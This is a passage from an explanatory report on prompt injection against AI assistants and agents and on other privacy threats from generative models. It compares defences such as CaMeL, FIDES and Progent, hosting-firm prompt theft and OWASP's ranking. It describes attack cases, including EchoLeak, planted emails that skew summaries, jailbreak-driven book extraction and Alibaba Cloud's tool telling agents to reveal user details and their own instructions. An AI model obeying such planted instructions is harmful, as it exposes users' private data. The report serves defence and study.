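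Claude Opus 5, released in July, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios, and that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's general test fell from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0%. The browser result is strong, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users face. The 2.0% can't safely be compared directly with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, because the two benchmarks may have used different attacks.

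Some published scores cannot be interpreted. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reported injection-resistance scores of 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3% for GPT-5.5 without describing what the test measured. He considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. Wallace and colleagues later reported that GPT-Red could reliably break OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5.

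Both companies have released newer models since. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not reveal the secret code in the extraction tests by Serpa and colleagues in October, but those tests used a direct attack and do not show how either model would handle a planted email. Newer models do not always resist better. On a test that OpenAI ran but did not describe, the failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, so a company that upgrades its model needs to test its product again.

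## Limiting the damage when an injection succeeds

Since no model resists every injection, security bodies advise developers to plan for successful ones. NIST (2025) suggests designing systems on the assumption that an injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends limiting a system's actions with ordinary software, which applies the same rules whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to OWASP's guidance, attackers can also inject a model that screens for injections. This is another reason to put the limits outside the model.

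David C tests a design by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the system's tools. An attacker with the email assistant's tools could read all the tenant's mail and write to anyone in her name. He writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting the tools, the task may not suit a language model.

### Permissions, connections and approval

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. If a tenant's email assistant can open only her landlord's message, it cannot leak her bank correspondence. But an hour later she may want it to search her whole mailbox. A product that requests permission only once, when she connects the mailbox, must request enough access for every later task.

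Permissions can also change during a task. David C describes a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. After reading the landlord's email, the assistant could do only what the landlord could do himself, such as send the tenant a message. The rule is simple, but so strict that it would also prevent the assistant from sending the landlord a document after reading his request for it.

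A developer can replace a general tool with narrower ones. For example, the assistant might have a tool that confirms a repair visit with the landlord and accepts only a date and a time, instead of one that sends any text to any address. An injection could then make the assistant book the wrong day, but could not make it send out bank correspondence. However, developers have to build such a tool for every job, and one general-purpose tool can undo the protection. Antigravity's model, for instance, used a command to display a file it was not allowed to open.

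Blocking outgoing connections removes one of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta. The weak point is usually the list of destinations that are still allowed, as it was in EchoLeak.

The remaining option is to ask the user before any risky action. This helps only if the software classifies the action as risky, and all EchoLeak needed was for an image to load in an answer. The user also needs enough information to decide, which for an email includes the recipient and the full text.

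Even with that information, people who receive many requests start approving them out of habit, so an approval step protects best when it appears rarely. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that this habit can affect even the most cautious users, and gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

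Attackers often need several attempts, so David C also advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early.

### One request through CaMeL

Most of these limits apply to a whole tool or a whole session. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It checks each tool call separately, using a record of where the data in the call came from. CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model reads untrusted text.

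Suppose an employee asks her assistant to send the notes from Monday's meeting to a client, whose address is in the project brief. The planning model receives her request and a list of tools. It does not receive the notes or the brief. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, along these lines:

```
notes = find_notes("Monday")
brief = open_file("project brief")
address = ask_reader("What is the client's email address?", brief)
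send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

1. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and a list of people allowed to read them.
2. It opens the brief and tags it as untrusted, because people outside the company can edit it.
3. It gives the brief to the second model, known as the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which here must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the brief.
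4. Before sending anything, it runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that examine the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allow or deny the call.

If the brief contains an instruction to forward the employee's inbox, the attack fails at the third step. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it cannot send mail, and the planning model wrote the program without reading the brief.

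An attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return a false address. Willison's original design had no protection against this, because the program would send the notes to whatever address the model returned. In CaMeL, the address fails the policy check because it came from an untrusted document and does not belong to a known contact, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it.

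CaMeL can't detect that the address is false, because a new client's real address would have the same tag and prompt the same question. The employee still has to decide, but only whether these notes should go to this address.

Willison points out that this design also helps privacy, because the company that runs the planning model receives the user's request but none of her mail or files. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a small model running on her own computer.

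### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

In the CaMeL team's own test on AgentDojo, none of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that the agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

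Other studies have found larger drops in the number of tasks completed with CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the number it completed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, but that seems true only for some models, tasks and policies. Banking is probably hard because many of the tasks involve paying a bill whose details are in a file, so the policy has to flag the payment.

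The tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if the user's bank balance meets a certain condition. CaMeL tags the variable as secret if it changes but leaves it untagged if it doesn't, even though the unchanged value reveals one bit of information, that the balance didn't meet the condition. They also found a leak in the software that restarts CaMeL after an error, which could let an attacker repeat such a test and recover a whole secret bit by bit.

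Refused requests can also leak data, even when the policy works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for an agent that reads private notes and can send public email, that CaMeL-style tags prevent the notes from leaking no matter how the quarantined model behaves. The guarantee fails if an attacker can see the contents of refused requests, because those contents may depend on the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

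Some of these problems look fixable. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that the language's tracking covers every step. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL detects a rule violation only when the plan reaches the forbidden call, which can waste the work done up to that point. Nikolaou and colleagues' system instead checks the whole program before it runs and has the planning model repair any violation.

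### FIDES and the labels on data

FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

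{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

Two policies use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A developer can adjust the first policy for a particular tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. That version would stop the agent from sending the meeting notes to an address it found in the brief.

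CaMeL's planning model writes its program in advance, while the one in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planning model by storing it under a variable name, which the model can use without reading the text. If the next step depends on the text, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

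On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, no attacks on FIDES succeeded, although AgentDojo counted three successes that the researchers examined and rejected. The same policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can complete more tasks under them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

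| Task environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected one. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

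The perfect security result depended on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test. A company labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one missed label could let an attack through.

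### Progent and its changing permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each task. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any untrusted data, and can propose new ones as the agent learns more.

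An injection might persuade that model to propose a dangerous permission, so a separate program called a solver checks each proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Permissions can shrink automatically but need approval to grow. In AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, few enough that a user might actually read them.

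Progent does not track where a value came from. In the meeting notes example, if the first rules let the agent email any address, Progent would allow a false address from the brief. The model might even narrow the rules to allow only that address, and the solver would accept the change. If the first rules did not allow email at all, adding the address would need approval.

With GPT-4o and fixed attacks, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the rules automatically to represent a careless user. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Having a person review the initial rules and every expansion reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed that this person was alert to security and would reject an attacker's address.

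They also tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes the rules, again approving every expansion. Narisetty and colleagues report success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%. Ma and colleagues' attacks were somewhat more successful, working against GPT-4o-mini in 7.7% of cases with Progent in place, down from 52.4% without it. In their tests, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

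Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the malicious action as already authorised. They ran each test three times on the first eight user tasks in each of three environments. The table gives average percentages, with task completion measured during the fixed attacks.

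| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

No attack worked in the workspace environment even without a defence, so its results lower the averages without testing Progent. Across banking and Slack alone, the average attack success rate was 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent under the fixed attack and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive one. Progent greatly reduced attack success in both environments.

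The adaptive result is weaker evidence. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so it was probably not a good attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its reassuring wording made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They did not test the obvious way around Progent, which is an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. They are open about these limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach.

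Usefulness fell much more than in the other tests. Protected runs completed 27.1% of tasks, compared with 45.2% without protection, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A small model may write poor rules, so the drop might be smaller with a stronger one.

### Product rules that give up features

Simpler rules can protect a product without tracking data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, limits an agent to no more than two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

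The tenant's assistant has all three. Under the rule, it could read the landlord's email and search her mailbox, but a person would have to approve anything it sent. Alternatively, it could reply on its own, but only to messages she had written herself, which would be of little use. A developer can apply the rule without knowing how well the model resists attacks. However, the assistant can then no longer handle incoming mail unattended, which many people would want it to do.

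The rule still allows the combination Willison objected to. For example, an agent that reads strangers' comments and can post from a company's public account could publish a false announcement.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper of the same name by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that makes a similar trade-off. Its patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction may matter little to a company that needs an agent for one predictable job, but it makes a general-purpose assistant much less appealing.

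OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. The model can still read planted text and follow it. The setting also restricts what ChatGPT can do for the user, because even opening a live web page requires a request. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that a flaw in another ChatGPT feature had allowed data to bypass these limits until OpenAI patched it in September.

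### False summaries and other gaps

None of these designs stops a planted sentence from making a summary false. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. FIDES then sends the empty summary to the right person without violating any policy. A policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent could not send a summary of anyone else's email.

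CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks from their goals, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address attacks that affect only the agent's text. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, reasoning that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could change its information.

A false summary can still lead to a harmful action if the user believes it. If the assistant tells the tenant that her landlord has new bank details, she may change the payment herself. The software has no basis for blocking the change, because the instruction does come from the user.

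Some tasks require an agent to base its actions on untrusted text, such as adding an event to a calendar if an email proposes a meeting, or working through a shared to-do list. Ma and colleagues found that for many such tasks, Progent and a similar system allowed only tools that read data. This blocks the attacker's action, but also any legitimate to-do item that requires changing data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

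CaMeL, FIDES and Progent also treat the user's message as trusted. If the user pastes in text written by an attacker, or a link fills in the message for her, the attacker's words can shape the plan or the rules from the start. For the same reason, the designs offer little protection against direct injection, where the user is the attacker. The online shop would therefore still need to restrict the assistant's database account.

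## How prompt injection compares with other threats to privacy

Whether prompt injection is the main way generative models compromise privacy depends on the measure. In some products, an injection can reach more private data than other attacks can. Experts also rank prompt injection first, but it did not cause the most incidents in the largest count so far.

The table compares prompt injection with five other threats. Real harm here means that someone outside a research team obtained or saw private data.

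| Threat | Data exposed | Access the attacker needs | Evidence of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Anything in the assistant's context or within reach of its tools | A way to put text where the assistant will read it | Many demonstrations on live products, hardly any confirmed thefts |
| Extraction of memorised training data | Text the developer trained on, mostly from the public web | Ordinary use of the model | Researchers have recovered real people's contact details, with little sign of misuse by others |
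| Inference about who was in the training data | Whether one particular record was included | A copy of the record, and usually the model's token probabilities | Little or none outside research |
| Users' oversharing | Whatever people type, paste or upload | Sometimes only a search engine | Hundreds of thousands of chats appeared in search results in 2025 |
| Theft from AI providers | The full context of each request the thief copies | A break-in, or a business that handles the requests | Thieves took and used planted login keys in 2026 |
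| Ordinary software flaws | Chat histories, account and payment details | Anything from a link the victim opens to nothing at all | A bug showed some ChatGPT users other people's details in 2023 |

An attacker who put an injection in the landlord's email could have the tenant's assistant search her whole mailbox for whatever the attacker specified. Someone extracting a model's training data could not get last week's message from her bank, because no developer had trained on it. A thief inside the company that runs the model would get each request she sent and whatever the software had added to the context, but not messages her assistant had never retrieved.

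If a single victim's assistant has wide permissions, only a takeover of her accounts or computer would give an attacker more than an injection could. But a break-in at a provider can expose every customer at once, whereas an injection has to reach each victim's assistant and work there. A stranger has almost no way to inject a chatbot that has no tools and reads nothing from outside, but its users can still share too much and thieves can still break into its provider.

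### Memorised training data

A model can reproduce some of its training text word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training example *x* extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt *p* such that

*f*(*p*) = *x*

where *f* is the model. The attacker doesn't need to plant a document or find a victim. The hard part is telling real training text from text the model has made up, so Nasr and colleagues searched several terabytes of web text for matching passages of at least 50 tokens.

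Researchers found an odd request that made ChatGPT stop answering like a chatbot and produce text resembling its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

Later models also memorised long texts. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without one. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. These results don't show how much text someone could extract from the four models' successors.

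In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a text the more often it appears in their training data. A famous novel like Harry Potter is therefore an easy target, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, while a private person's phone number may be on only one page. However, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2 to produce an individual's name, email address, phone number and postal address, and some of the text they recovered came from a single document.

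An attacker who gets a model to reproduce its training text has little control over whose details come out. Someone looking for a particular person's address would usually do better with a search engine, since most of the training text was public. The model adds to the harm when the text is no longer public, because it may still reproduce what was on a web page that someone has had taken down.

Extraction is a bigger threat when a company fine-tunes a model on private records. The online shop could protect its customers from a malicious prompt by giving the assistant a database account that reads only one customer's record. But if the shop fine-tuned the model on customers' complaints, the restricted account would not protect any complaints the model had memorised, because every user queries the same weights.

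### Inference about who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. The simplest test uses the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the text. The attacker calculates the loss ℓ(*x*) for a record *x* and guesses that the record was in the training data if

ℓ(*x*) < τ

for some threshold τ. The attacker already has the record, so the answer adds one fact about it. That fact can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a person's presence in the data would reveal the diagnosis.

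For large language models, such tests have mostly worked badly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. Each text usually appears only once or a few times in a vast set of training data, and much of the text outside that set is very similar. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs far more computation because it involves training many comparison models. It did better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

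A weak test is even less useful when few people are in the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test flags 10% of the people who are in a dataset and 5% of those who are not, and that one person in 100 is in it. The chance that a flagged person really is in the data is

(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. An attacker would learn almost nothing about any individual. Membership inference is more useful for auditing a developer's data than for stealing anyone's secrets, and on present evidence it is the weakest of the six threats.

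### What users give away themselves

Oversharing can expose private data without any attack on the model. In 2023, Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. This put the code outside the company's control, whether or not anyone at OpenAI read it.

More people can see the data when a product makes a private chat public. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Users had pressed a share button, which created a web page that search engines could read. Many users probably thought they were sending a link to one person. Some conversations contained medical questions and personal details.

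This confirmed exposure is much larger than any described so far for prompt injection, and it also affected people without agents or connected mailboxes. But users had typed or uploaded everything that leaked, so a cautious user could have limited the damage. The tenant could not protect herself from an injection in the same way, because her mailbox contains messages from other people.

### Prompt theft at hosting firms

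In November 2026, researchers revealed that thieves had been copying AI requests from companies that run models for others. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, describes a test in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) in which the company seeded two million prompts with canary tokens. These are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them.

Dragos sent prompts between July and November and watched for activity, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Since each link and set of keys appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used either must have seen that prompt or a copy.

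The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thief obtained a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every planted request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran. The thief therefore seems to have copied requests where they first arrived, without having to trick a model.

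The thief tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and passwords in the cloud account, and tried to create new users to keep access. The account was empty, so this did no damage. But the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those requests too. That inference is strong if the thief took every planted request. Nobody has said which customers lost data or whether anyone has misused it.

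Each request contains the model's whole context. One stolen request from the tenant's assistant would include the system prompt, her question, the landlord's email and anything else the software had retrieved. Training the model to resist injections would not protect any of it. Restricting what the assistant retrieves would help a little, because less of her mail would pass through the provider.

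Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which is meant to stop a provider from storing prompts after processing them. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," according to The Hacker News. An intruder can still copy a request when it arrives.

Dragos also found prompts leaking without a break-in. On one marketplace, people offered access to models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One of them, apparently working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them. This person tested a key that had come through another company, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

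From July to October, Dragos sent planted prompts to models made by a Chinese AI lab it did not name. The lab opened the links in over half of the prompts, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. An automated program could open a link, but in one case people were clearly involved. Someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

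OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for a particular model, from its Zero Data Retention scheme. It said its own systems had not been breached and that it had notified customers who might be affected. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.

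Canary tokens would not detect someone who read the prompts without using the links or keys, so the providers that Dragos tested had at least three breaches.

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

AI services are also websites and have the same kinds of bugs as other websites. In March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, although nobody had attacked the service. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

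A more recent flaw gave an attacker access to people's whole chat histories. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Parameter used an ordinary shared conversation to run their own code in the account of anyone who opened the link. In the first version, the code ran only after the victim clicked a preview button, but a later version ran without any click. The code listed the victim's recent conversations, opened one that had never been shared, and sent part of it to the researchers' server.

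ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a conversation. Because anyone could have written that page, ChatGPT isolates it in a frame that can't read the rest of the site. Parameter found a way to send messages out of the frame without breaking that isolation. A mathematics library on the main ChatGPT page accepted messages without checking who had sent them. If a message contained web code, the main page ran it as if it were part of ChatGPT.

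The attack on ChatGPT that Parameter reported resembled prompt injection in that it got untrusted content treated as trusted. But it did not require a language model to follow an instruction, and the flaw could be fixed exactly, because browsers let a page check where a message came from and reject it. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and by 26 October ChatGPT rejected the messages that the attack relied on. OpenAI gave the flaw its most serious rating. Parameter tested the attack on separate accounts and reported no use against real users.

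For someone who uses ChatGPT as a private diary, this link could have exposed more than most published prompt injections did. EchoLeak, for example, could send out only what Copilot had in its context when it answered. The main difference from prompt injection is that OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported, closed this flaw completely, whereas a vendor that blocks one route for injected data still has a model that may follow the next planted instruction.

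### OWASP's 2026 ranking

The best-known expert ranking is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, and its August 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. It then gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to the incident data, so that one unusual year of data could not overrule the vote.

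Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Sensitive information disclosure came second, and its ranking closely matched the incident data. This category covers confidential data that a system exposes through an unauthorised channel, typically data that users entered by accident and the system later revealed to someone else.

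The weights alone don't explain how prompt injection stayed in first place. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two positions. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its average would have been at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure came second on both lists, its average rank would have been 2, ahead of prompt injection's. OWASP must have combined the lists some other way, perhaps with scores that reflected a large lead in the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason prompt injection kept its place.

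The two leading entries also overlap. Prompt injection is a method of attack and disclosure is a possible result, so a planted email that made an assistant leak a contract would fit both. OWASP's software may have counted some injections as disclosures. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, also overlaps with prompt injection, because an injection does more damage when the agent has too many permissions.

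The list covers all kinds of harm from applications built on language models, so it is not a ranking of threats to privacy either. Entries such as misinformation and runaway computing costs have little to do with private data, and practitioners who put prompt injection first may have been thinking of deleted files or fraudulent payments.

The incident records include some injections that hurt nobody and probably miss others. A vulnerability database lists flaws, many of which researchers found before anyone else did. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry in one although it has no known victims. A company that repairs a flaw on its own servers may never submit an entry, and many AI assistants run on their companies' servers.

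### Two explanations for the low count

In its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes the gap between the vote and the incidents to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." If so, the public record understates the risk. Alternatively, there may be few attacks because few attackers have yet found a way to profit from prompt injection.

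Both explanations predict few recorded incidents, but they differ on what should happen when the defences fail. Microsoft took about five months to repair EchoLeak, and the Grok flaw still worked eleven weeks after xAI heard about it. Anyone who had found these flaws could have used them during that time, but no one is known to have done so. Defensive effort could explain that only by making the flaws hard to find. Aim Security's researchers spent about three months on Copilot, and a criminal might have found easier ways to make money in that time.

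Another test is to look for attempts. A filter can stop an assistant from obeying an instruction planted in a web page, but it doesn't remove the instruction from the page. If many criminals were trying and failing, their instructions should still be online.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. The researchers first searched for common injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

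Most of the rest did not target anyone's data. Some site owners planted jokes, such as invisible instructions for AI systems to change their tone. Others wanted an assistant to add useful context to its summary, recommend their business or stay away from their site. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete the files of anyone whose assistant followed them. The theft attempts were crude, and one was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work.

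Google reported that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the share of injections that were malicious. The increase is hard to interpret without a starting number, since even a rise from 25 pages to 33 would be 32%. The description of a "small number" of theft attempts suggests that the total was not large.

These results favour the view that few attackers profit from prompt injection. Google itself points to effort and reward, noting that such attacks used to seem exotic and difficult, and that compromised AI systems often failed to follow the attacker's instructions reliably. Defences may also have deterred attackers, because those who expect to fail may not bother to plant malicious prompts.

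The survey could not cover the places where a serious data thief would be most likely to plant a prompt injection. It searched Common Crawl, which contains no private email, calendar invitations or company documents and leaves out most social media. A search for known phrases also misses attacks with unusual wording. It might well have missed EchoLeak's planted email, which was worded as ordinary instructions to an employee, even if the email had been on a public page.

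People quoted by ReversingLabs disagree about how well the defences are working. Security engineer Advait Patel takes the low number of incidents as a sign that they work. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be right if the protection comes mainly from limiting what a system can do, as OWASP recommends. But if Wilson is right, the models' own resistance is a poor explanation for the low number of incidents.

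The hosting-firm thefts show that criminals want the contents of prompts and will quickly try any login keys they find. The thieves got the prompts through ordinary break-ins, which captured every request in a stream of traffic and did not depend on whether a model followed injected instructions. As long as break-ins are easier, an attacker who wants private data has less reason to write injections.

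Some injections may also succeed without anyone noticing. The employee attacked through EchoLeak might have seen only a broken image, and the request in ShadowLeak came from OpenAI's computers, where an employer could not see it. Neither OWASP's count nor Google's survey can rule out undetected theft, although large-scale theft would probably have been discovered through misuse of the stolen data.

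### Signs of wider use

Prompt injection attacks may be getting easier to carry out. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. Such tools let people try attacks they could not design themselves, which could increase the number of attempts even if most still failed. The report and the phishing emails that Barracuda found are evidence that criminals are interested, but developing tools does not show that they have stolen data with them. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

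A clearer attempt to collect data came from a large company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case that a developer posting as ZengLeiPro reported in December 2026. He reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started returning instructions addressed to his AI agent. He had been using the agent to manage cloud services, and after about an hour some of his requests began to fail. Instead of a normal answer, the service returned a block of English text presented as a technical requirement.

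The text contained instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name, the email address attached to the user's code, the computer's public internet address and the location of the project's code. The agent was also told to report its model, its current task, the instructions it was following and its tools. The cloud service needed none of this information to answer the requests.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a security rule, and that the prompt was meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text after a single request. An earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account or computer, but that is a guess. Another forum user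 could not reproduce the behaviour.

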